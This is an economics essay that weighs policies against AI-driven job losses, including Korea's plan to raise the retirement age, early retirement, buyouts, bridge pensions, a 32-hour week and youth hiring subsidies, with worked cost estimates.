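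A study from the Korea Labor Institute found that exposure to generative AI had no significant effect on employment between 2018 and 2023, overall or in any age group, and a positive effect for highly skilled workers. This is weak reassurance, because the data stop a year after ChatGPT's release. 房 (2026), in *AIと韓国労働市場の変化*, also reports a check on the years 2015 to 2018, before generative AI could have affected employment. The exposed occupations were already growing faster then, so the method could miss jobs lost to AI.

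AI probably explains part of the decline in software and publishing, which is far larger than the fall in population. The 2016 rule is a less likely cause of the changes after 2022, because it had been in force for years. It may still have contributed to them, since a firm with expensive older staff has more reason to try software instead of hiring someone new. Comparing firms with the same exposure to AI but different numbers of staff near 60 would help show whether this happens.

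### The bill to raise the age to 65

Koreans can now draw the national pension at 63. The age rises to 64 in 2028 and 65 in 2033, so someone who has to retire at 60 may have five years with neither a wage nor a pension (Yoon 2026, *Retire at 60, get a pension at 65*). Pension payments also average only 880,000 won a month, while a single person needs an estimated 1.54 million won for basic living costs.

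Both union federations want the retirement age raised to 65 immediately. They reject phasing in the increase or making it conditional on changes to pay. Employers say the unions' proposal would raise their costs, reduce hiring and mainly benefit people who already have good jobs in large firms and the public sector. They want to choose which retired workers to rehire.

After failing to reach an agreement in 20 months, the governing Democratic Party filed its own bill on 3 December 2026 (장, 2026, *與, 2037년 ‘65세 정년’ 법안 발의…2028년부터 재고용 의무화*). It wants to pass the bill by the end of the year. The retirement age would rise to 61 in 2029 and by another year every two years, reaching 65 in 2037. From 2028 employers would also have to rehire retirees who want to stay, at first for one year. *2037년 법정 정년 65세로…2028년부터 퇴직 후 재고용* (한 and 옥, 2026) shows the effect on each year of birth. The last column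 follows from those ages, ignoring exact birthdays.

| Born | Retirement age | Can stay until, with rehiring | Last year of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 60 | 60 | 2027 |
| 1968 | 60 | 61 | 2029 |
| 1969 | 61 | 62 | 2031 |
| 1970 | 62 | 63 | 2033 |
| 1971 | 63 | 64 | 2035 |
| 1972 | 64 | 65 | 2037 |
| 1973 | 65 | 65 | 2038 |

If everyone stays as long as the bill allows, nobody reaches the age limit in 2028, 2030, 2032, 2034 or 2036. Employers would have about half the usual number of compulsory retirements for ten years. This is more gradual than the jump from 55 to 60, and the KDI results suggest that gradual change does less harm, but there would still be fewer vacancies throughout that long period. The party has promised measures to protect young jobseekers but has not yet said what they are.

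AI could make the effect of later retirement on young workers smaller or larger than it was in 2016. It could be smaller where firms have already stopped hiring beginners, because they have no recruits left to cut. It could be larger where firms still hire beginners, because a firm that needs money to pay its older staff can now cut recruits and use AI to do some of their work.

Pay is the hardest part of the dispute. Employers now need the consent of a majority of their staff to change workplace rules to the staff's disadvantage. The bill would temporarily let them change pay for the extended years after only consulting staff. Employers want this exemption to be permanent, and unions want it removed.

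### Rehiring on new pay

The Bank of Korea prefers to leave the retirement age at 60 and have firms rehire retirees on new contracts, with pay that reflects the job. It would begin with subsidies and make rehiring compulsory only later, because requiring it immediately would give workers the bargaining power to keep their old pay.

The Bank's simulation uses a 40% pay cut, roughly what happened in Japan. In the fixed-wage-bill example, with overheads included for both groups, that cut lowers the maximum loss from 1.27 recruits per older worker to 0.76. The remaining risk depends on whom the firm rehires. If it keeps only people whose work is worth their new wage, it has little reason to hire fewer young people. If it has to take everyone who asks, as the bill would require with narrow exceptions, some will cost more than they produce. The drawback of selection for workers is that an employer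 can turn them away five years before their pension.

Asia Economy cites a Korea Labor Institute analysis in which workplaces that rehired retirees increased youth employment, while those that raised or abolished their retirement age reduced it. This supports the Bank's proposal less than it seems to, because firms chose their own policy, and those short of workers had good reason both to rehire retirees and to recruit young people. The Bank also reports that rehiring is more common at firms where pay depends less on seniority, so older workers may already have been cheaper for these firms to keep.

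Japan has the longest experience. A 2004 law required employers to secure work for people up to 65, but let employers choose whether to rehire workers, raise the retirement age or abolish it. The minimum retirement age stayed at 60. By the end of 2024, 67.4% of firms with at least 21 employees had chosen rehiring. The state adds up to 10% to the wages of people whose pay has dropped below 75% of what they earned at 60.

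Korean supporters of rehiring cite Japan's rules and pay cuts, but offer no estimate of what happened to young Japanese workers. Japan's experience shows that firms will keep many people past 60 if they can pay them less. The system's popularity with employers does not show whether they hired fewer beginners as a result.

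## Which policies could cushion AI job losses

Five questions settle most of the argument about any policy meant to soften AI's effect on jobs:

1. Is the loss of work temporary?
2. Would a person do the work that becomes free, or would software do it?
3. Does the policy make an hour of human work more expensive?
4. Can the government end the policy when it stops being useful?
5. What does each additional job, or each protected income, cost?

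The hourly cost of labor matters more than it did in the 1980s because AI gives employers an alternative to people in many more kinds of work. A policy can fail some of these tests and still be worth having. Pensions for laid-off miners, for example, create no jobs but may be a good way to support them.

### Early retirement as public policy

Some people are again proposing early retirement as a response to automation. *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Jamie Dimon, head of JPMorgan Chase, suggested in March 2026 that governments reward companies for retraining people, moving them or retiring them early. Khaleej Times' *UAE* (2024) describes a proposal in the United Arab Emirates to let citizens near retirement leave early if AI could do their jobs.

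If either an older or a younger worker has to be out of work, the older one may mind less. A 62-year-old has little time to learn a new trade and may be glad to stop, while a 25-year-old who misses the first years of a career may never catch up. But under the Emirati proposal, AI would do the retiree's work by design, so no young person would get it.

The cost per job is also high. In the earlier hypothetical scheme, 1,000 additional exits led to 200 jobs for young people. Suppose each pension costs £20,000 a year and, as in Britain's Job Release Scheme, about half of the recipients would have stopped working anyway. The state then pays for 2,000 pensions at £40 million a year, or £200,000 a year for each youth job. If AI replaces half of the posts that firms would have refilled, the cost doubles to £400,000. Neither figure counts the jobs lost to higher taxes.

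A replacement condition lowers the cost of each additional youth job. If employers have to hire a jobless young person for each of the 1,000 additional leavers, and would have made half of those hires anyway, the scheme adds 500 youth jobs at a cost of £80,000 a year each. The condition also stops participating firms from giving retirees' work to software, a use it lacked in the 1980s, but firms that want to use software can stay out of the scheme.

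Such a scheme makes most sense in a short emergency, with a closing date already in the law. After it closes, the state still has to keep paying those who have already joined, as happened in France.

### Buyouts and compulsory retirement

Large employers now use early exit mainly to reduce headcount. In April 2026 Microsoft offered voluntary retirement to about 7% of its American workforce, or roughly 8,750 people, based on their age and length of service (Bloomberg, 2026, *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to About 7% of US Workers*). In October it offered buyouts to 60,000 employees (Deutscher, 2026, *Microsoft offers voluntary buyouts to 60,000 employees amid AI investments*), nearly 30% of its workforce, as it trimmed costs while spending billions on data centres (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift*). A week later Google extended its own exit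 programme to Canada, France, Germany, Japan and Switzerland (Mion, 2026, *Google expands voluntary buyouts to 5 countries*).

Canada's federal government is doing something similar, though it gives no sign that AI is the reason. It wants to cut the public service to roughly 330,000 people, through voluntary departures as far as possible, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. Employees could apply until 24 July 2026 to retire early on an unreduced pension, under the terms in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Applications now open for the Early Retirement Incentive Program* (2026).

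Under the programme, a 50-year-old with 25 years of service can immediately draw a pension of half their best years' earnings, according to *Early Retirement Incentive Confirmed* by the professional employees' union PIPSC. Without the programme, the penalty for leaving ten years early would halve that pension. The union still objects because the cost of at least C$1.5 billion comes out of a pension surplus to which employees contributed half.

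These programmes can spare people from dismissal, but they don't free jobs for the young, because the employers want fewer staff. If a company wants to cut 1,000 jobs and 600 people volunteer to leave, it has to dismiss only 400. The 600 leave with money they were willing to accept, and in a private company the taxpayer doesn't pay for it. That is an advantage over compulsory layoffs, even though total employment is no higher.

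Bianchi and Paradisi accept that buyouts can open senior positions, but they warn that employers are likely to lose their most productive older workers. An able 58-year-old on a high salary gets the largest payment and can most easily find another job. Employers could limit this problem by offering everyone the same sum, since Britain's flat-rate allowance attracted low-paid workers. When the most productive older workers do leave, AI makes the loss more damaging, because experience seems to be what AI replaces least.

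Compulsory retirement avoids this kind of selection and lets firms plan promotions around a known date. But Bianchi and Paradisi reject it because it forces out effective workers, and people who can't afford to stop working, solely on the basis of age. The United States banned it for most occupations in 1986, with a few exceptions such as airline pilots. It is also a poorly targeted response to AI, because it removes a 65-year-old nurse, whose work AI can hardly do, as readily as a 65-year-old bookkeeper, and the employer can still use software instead of hiring a new bookkeeper.

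One proposal is for firms to use their older staff to train the young. But employer-paid training in the United States has declined since the early 2000s, so firms will probably need some outside money to do this.

### Bridge pensions when the work has gone

A bridge pension gives older people who have already lost their jobs an income until their normal pension begins. Germany's 2020 law on ending coal power provides one for people aged 58 or over who lose their jobs at coal-fired power stations or lignite mines because of the phase-out. They can draw this adjustment allowance for up to five years, and the state also makes up for the reduction in their pensions if they start them early. The government set aside up to €4.8 billion for this. An older version of the allowance helped Germany close its hard-coal mines, the last of them in 2018, with hardly any compulsory dismissals.

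The case for the allowance is that the miner's alternatives are poor. It isn't expected to free a job for a school-leaver, because the mine has closed. A €20,000 course that raised a person's earnings by €4,000 a year would take five years to pay for itself, which is fine at 35 but too long at 62, close to retirement. Moving to another region for a three-year job also makes little sense.

The cost of a bridge pension should be measured per income protected. If the pension pays £20,000 a year and a quarter of recipients would otherwise have found work, the state spends about £26,700 a year (20,000 ÷ 0.75) for each person who had no alternative. It also loses the taxes that the quarter who would have worked would have paid. Protecting an income this way costs much less than using the same pension to create a job for a young person, but the two benefits are different.

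Deciding who should be eligible is difficult. Austria offered its long unemployment benefit to older workers from any industry in the steel districts, and eligible men then became unemployed about a third more often. Germany limits this risk by tying its coal allowance to the closure of particular workplaces. That rule would be hard to apply to AI, which is unlikely to close offices on published dates. An insurer might instead cut its claims department by a tenth each year for a decade. And some employers already blame AI for redundancies they wanted to make anyway.

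A government could instead require applicants to have lost a job involuntarily, worked for many years in an occupation whose total employment has fallen by a fifth, and looked for work for a year. These numbers are only examples, but such rules would keep the scheme small today, because employment of Americans over 50 has barely fallen behind in exposed occupations.

Wage insurance is an alternative for people who can find work only at lower pay. Someone whose salary falls from £40,000 to £30,000 might receive half the difference, £5,000 a year, for a limited time. That costs a quarter as much as the bridge pension above, and the person keeps paying taxes. Anthropic (2026) recommends it in an economic policy framework for the United States, citing American evidence that wage insurance got people back to work and paid for itself, but adds that studies from Canada and Germany were less encouraging.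 A sensible policy would offer wage insurance first and keep bridge pensions for those who still find no work.

### A 32-hour week

On 8 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Mark Takano announced that they were reintroducing a bill to cut the standard American workweek from 40 hours to 32 with no loss of pay. Sanders's office reports in *Sanders, Takano Reintroduce Bill to Move Toward 32-Hour Workweek* that the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, supports the bill, as do unions of car workers, nurses and service employees. Sanders argues that workers should share in the gains from AI. Neither he nor Takano promises that the bill would create jobs.

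The 2024 version, the U.S. Senate's *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act*, would lower the weekly limit by two hours a year until it reached 32. Employers would have to pay time and a half for any hours beyond the limit and could not cut affected employees' weekly pay. Someone who earns $20 an hour makes $800 in a 40-hour week, and keeping that pay at 32 hours would raise the hourly rate to $25. If the employer still wanted 40 hours, the other eight would cost $37.50 each, raising the weekly cost to $1,100. Hiring someone else for those eight hours at $25 could be cheaper, which is the best argument that the bill would spread work.

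But an hour of work would still cost 25% more, unless productivity rose. If employers responded as they did in Portugal, where the elasticity of labour demand (ε) was −1.48, a 25% rise would cut headcount by about 10%. Portugal's hourly wage rose by only 6%, so this estimate extrapolates far beyond the evidence, but it gives no reason to expect more jobs.

AI could change the result by raising productivity. Suppose it lets an employer's 100 workers produce 25% more per hour, and the software costs nothing. The table shows the employer's headcount afterwards if it keeps the 40-hour week and if it moves to 32 hours at full pay.

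| ε | 40-hour week | 32-hour week, same weekly pay |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 89 | 100 |
| −1 | 100 | 100 |
| −1.5 | 112 | 100 |

With the shorter week, workers take the whole productivity gain as free time, so the cost of producing each unit stays the same and the firm needs the same number of people. With the longer week, costs fall and the firm can sell more. Shorter hours therefore save jobs if a lower price would raise sales only a little, but prevent new jobs if it would raise sales a lot.

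A law can't easily pick out the workplaces in the top row, so it would also apply to restaurants and care homes where AI has raised output very little. It would also miss many of the people most exposed to AI. *Rep. Takano, Sen. Sanders Reintroduce 32 Hour Workweek Act* (2026), from Representative Mark Takano's office, describes a bill that limits the change to "nonexempt" employees, those entitled to overtime pay. American law exempts many software developers, lawyers and other salaried professionals.

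OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, suggests a more cautious route in an April 2026 policy paper. Firms would run temporary trials of a 32-hour week without cutting pay, while keeping output constant, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says AI could mean a 4-day week*. They could try this where AI has saved time and drop it where it hasn't, so it is much easier to reverse than a law. But because output stays constant, the trials could only show whether a company can keep all its staff when AI would have let it manage with fewer.

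### Short-time work and credits for keeping staff

Ordinary short-time work is a poor response to automation, because a law firm whose software now drafts its contracts will not need the old hours back next year. It would be useful if AI caused a recession in some other way. For example, if investors lost faith in AI and a financial crisis followed, a machine-tool maker might lose its orders for a year and then recover. Short-time work would suit that firm as well as it suited similar firms in 2009.

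Linking support to training is more promising where the firm has other work to offer. An employer usually knows better than a public training agency what its workers can do and which jobs it needs to fill. Anthropic proposes tax credits, paid over several years, for companies that adopt AI and move people into "substantially different roles" instead of dismissing them. Angelo reports that OpenAI also wants incentives for firms to keep and retrain staff.

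The drawback is deadweight, since a company that would have moved 80 people to new roles anyway can claim for all 80. An employer can also make a role look different by changing its title. Anthropic itself mentions fraud, rule-breaking and the risk of keeping unproductive firms alive. Germany's qualification allowance at least requires the employer to pay for a real course.

Little public money is aimed at AI layoffs so far. The Australian state of Victoria announced an A$14 million plan in May 2026, including A$8.2 million for a "career rescue" scheme in industries at risk, according to FBC News' *Rescue package to shield workers from AI-driven cuts* (2026). The whole plan comes to about A$4 per worker in the state. It may help a few thousand people, but it would be too small if layoffs became common.

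All of these measures protect people who already have an employer, but AI seems to have done more harm to people without one. The most direct way to help them is to pay firms to hire them.

### Paying employers to hire the young

Britain offers a useful comparison because it is trying several policies at once. In early 2026, more than a million people aged 16 to 24 there were not in work, education or training. *Take a chance on me* (Cominetti, Diniz and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Resolution Foundation think tank, estimated what each policy would cost the state per extra young person in work for a year.

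| Policy | What the employer gets | Cost per extra year of work |
|---|---|---|
| Youth Jobs Grant | £3,000 for hiring someone aged 18–24 after six months on Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit | £37,000 |
| Jobs Guarantee | Wages for 25 hours a week for six months, for someone aged 18–24 after 18 months on Universal Credit | £38,000 |
| Scrapping employer payroll tax for under-25s | No payroll tax on any of its young staff | £132,000 |

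The tax cut would cost £5.1 billion a year and add 38,000 jobs. It is expensive because nearly all of the money would go to firms for young people they already employ. Employers currently pay no such tax for most workers under 21, so the cut would not help those workers.

The £3,000 grant costs so much per job for a similar reason. Even without help, 44% of the eligible young people find work within a year. Cominetti and colleagues assume 86% of the grants will go to hires firms would have made anyway. Only 14 in 100 grants would then lead to an extra job, so each extra job would cost £3,000 ÷ 0.14, or about £21,400. Their figure of £37,000 per full year of extra work implies that the average extra job lasts about seven months.

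These estimates depend heavily on the assumed deadweight. A year of extra work would cost about £21,000 at the 76% deadweight found in a similar British scheme of 2012 to 2015, and about £128,000 at the 96% found in an American one. For the Jobs Guarantee, Cominetti and colleagues consider anything from zero to 83% possible, which gives a range of £22,000 to £129,000. At the highest deadweight, both schemes would be about as wasteful as the tax cut. The targeted schemes are probably better value, but their advantage could be much smaller than in the central estimates.

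A firm can also use the Jobs Guarantee to fill a vacancy it already had. The young person who gets that job may displace another applicant, as the help for French graduates seems to have done. Requiring subsidised jobs to be new would reduce this displacement if officials checked that they were. Making employers repay the subsidy when they dismiss a recruit early might also reduce it. In a German programme with such a rule, only 20 to 30% of the subsidised hires would have happened anyway. But that programme served people who had great difficulty finding work, so Britain might not get the same result by copying the rule.

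Expanding both schemes as Cominetti and colleagues recommend would add about 37,000 jobs a year for around £740 million in total. The tax cut would add a similar number, 38,000, at seven times the cost, but most of the subsidised jobs would last only six or seven months. The gain from the schemes is therefore closer to 20,000 full years of work, enough to employ about 2% of the young people who are out of work and education for a year.

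Young people who start work also pay taxes and stop claiming benefits. The state gains about £6,400 a year when someone aged 21 to 24 leaves Universal Credit for a 25-hour job on the minimum wage. This reduces the £38,000 to about £32,000, which is still nearly twice the £16,500 the job pays.

A lower minimum wage for young people could make them cheaper to hire without public money. Cominetti and colleagues estimate that 15,000 more people under 21 would have had jobs in 2025–26 if their minimum wage had kept its 2023 ratio to the adult rate. But 230,000 others would have earned £379 million less in total, so young workers would have lost about £25,000 in pay for each extra job.

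### What happened in Sweden

Sweden tried the general tax cut on a large scale. Between 2007 and 2009 it roughly halved the payroll tax on young workers, from 31% of pay to about 15%, and kept the cut for several years. Emmanuel Saez, Benjamin Schoefer and David Seim found that the employment rate of eligible young people rose by 2 to 3 percentage points. Their take-home pay did not rise relative to that of slightly older workers, so the tax cut made them cheaper to employ. Firms with many young workers also grew and paid all of their staff more.

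This is better evidence than a forecast, but the policy isn't cheap. If half of the age group had jobs at the start, a rise of 2.5 percentage points adds one job for every 20. The state gives up 16% of pay on all 21 jobs, so it spends about 3.4 years' pay (21 × 0.16) for each extra year of work.

In a follow-up study cited by Cominetti and colleagues, the same economists found that many of the additional young workers still had jobs when they became too old for the tax cut. Counting those later years lowers the cost per year of work. However, most of the initial gain came from young people staying in their jobs longer, not from more hiring. AI's effect in the United States has come mainly through reduced hiring, so the same tax cut might do less to counter it.

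Bianchi and Paradisi also object that, in a firm that isn't growing, a subsidised recruit may push out an older worker instead of adding to the staff. They add that the subsidy may lead young people to start their careers at weak firms that depend on it, where they learn less. Both are good reasons to pay only for jobs that come with training and to exclude employers who replace existing staff.

When AI can do the same work for less, a wage subsidy must also cover the difference in cost for as long as it lasts. In the earlier example, software did an hour of a junior analyst's work for €9, while a person cost €15. Covering the €6 difference takes about €9,600 over a year of 1,600 hours, so a single payment in the first months will not keep the person employed. The subsidy is worthwhile if the analyst learns to do work worth €25 an hour in three years. If AI improves as fast as the analyst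 does, the employer will need the subsidy indefinitely.

British rules would also exclude many of the graduates whom AI has kept out of work. Both schemes require at least six months on Universal Credit, but in 2025, 37% of young people outside work and education received no means-tested benefit. Apprenticeships could reach more of them. Cominetti and colleagues want to reserve public apprenticeship money in England for under-25s, which would free £1.55 billion a year, enough for 145,000 more young apprentices. But the money would come from training for older workers, some of whom may need to change occupation because of AI.

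The table lists the policies and their costs. The costs are not strictly comparable because they come from different countries and the first three are based on the invented examples above.

| Policy | Must the loss of work be temporary? | Who does the freed work? | Hourly cost of labour | Can the government end it? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General early retirement | Yes, for any gain in jobs | A person or AI, as the employer prefers | Rises with taxes | Slowly | About £200,000 a year per youth job |
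| Exit with a replacement condition | Yes | A person, if the firm joins | Rises with taxes | Slowly | About £80,000 a year per youth job |
| Bridge pension | No | Nobody | Rises slightly with taxes | Yes, if it covers a fixed group | About £26,700 a year per protected income |
| Employer buyout | No | Nobody, or AI | No change | Each offer ends by itself | The employer usually pays |
| Compulsory retirement | No | A person or AI | No change | Yes, by law | Lost output and taxes |
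| 32-hour week at full pay | No | Often nobody | Up 25%, less any productivity gain | With difficulty | France's 35-hour week: 63% of a year's wage per job saved |
| Short-time work | Yes | The same worker, later | Falls for the firm | Yes, though governments often extend it | France in 2009: 45% of a year's labour cost per job saved |
| Training-linked support | No, if the firm has other work | The same worker, in a new role | Falls for the firm | Yes | No reliable estimate |
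| Targeted youth hiring subsidy | No, if recruits learn to do what AI can't | A young person | Falls for new recruits | Yes | £37,000–38,000 per year of work |
| Youth payroll-tax cut | No | A young person | Falls for all young staff | Yes, as Sweden did | £132,000 per year of work |

### How the choice depends on AI's speed

If AI changes work slowly, the economy can create other jobs, and the main task is to help people move into them. Targeted hiring subsidies, wage insurance and training all do that without shrinking the labour force. Early retirement and a compulsory 32-hour week would reduce output without a lasting gain in jobs. Bridge pensions would be useful only to a small extent, in occupations that are disappearing.

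Temporary measures are more attractive if the shock is fast but passing. A young person who would otherwise wait years for a first job gains a lot from a subsidy that brings it forward, and an exit scheme with a strict replacement condition could help for a year or two. Short-time work suits firms whose orders will return. Governments could also slow the shock down. Dimon has raised the possibility of limiting mass layoffs and phasing in automation, according to Fortune, and Anthropic would support rules on the pace of displacement if unemployment reached about 10%. It argues that these rules would have to bind every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market. But firms that can't dismiss anyone may stop hiring, as they did in Portugal, which would protect existing workers while making it harder for beginners to find jobs.

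Nobody can be sure at the time whether a shock will pass. Measures that expire automatically, or that start and stop with the unemployment rate, limit the harm from guessing wrong. Anthropic favors extending unemployment benefits automatically when unemployment rises, and The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants safety nets with automatic triggers. But the overall unemployment rate would be a poor trigger for helping the young, because total employment can keep growing while beginners in exposed occupations lose out, as has happened in the United States. A trigger based on hiring or employment among people in their early twenties would respond sooner.

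If AI automated nearly all work, none of the schemes for sharing jobs would achieve much. A hiring subsidy, for example, would have to cover a growing gap between the cost of a person and the cost of AI. Anthropic warns that some measures it recommends for milder cases could do harm in this one, because they tie people's income more closely to having a job.

The earlier version of Korinek and Suh's model shows why income matters more in this case. With 300 machines, 100 people and 90% of tasks automated, output is 400 and each person earns 1. Wages total 100, and the other 300 goes to the machines' owners. Retirements would not raise the wage, but a 10% tax on the owners' income, shared equally among the 100 people, would give each another 0.3, a rise of 30% for anyone who lives on a wage. If the tax discouraged investment and there were only 270 machines, the wage would still be 1 and the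 payment would be 0.27.

AI companies have begun to discuss such policies openly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a universal basic income if demand for labour falls permanently, funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a public wealth fund that would give every American a stake in AI's growth, but describes the company's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, the OpenAI Foundation cites Norway's and Alaska's public funds as models and says it wants to test who would run such schemes and how they would raise money.

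Any fund of this kind takes a long time to build up. If a government put in £1,000 per person and the fund earned 5% a year after inflation, it would hold about £1,630 per person after ten years, enough to yield roughly £80 a year. To replace wages, it would need far larger contributions or many more years to grow, so if automation came quickly, most of the money would have to come from taxes. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) considers the taxation and ownership of capital together with support for people who lose their jobs.

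Some people would want to work even with a secure income. Anthropic suggests using part of the gains from AI to pay for more teachers, carers and others who work directly with people. Unlike early retirement or a shorter week, this would create more paid human work instead of dividing up what employers still offer.
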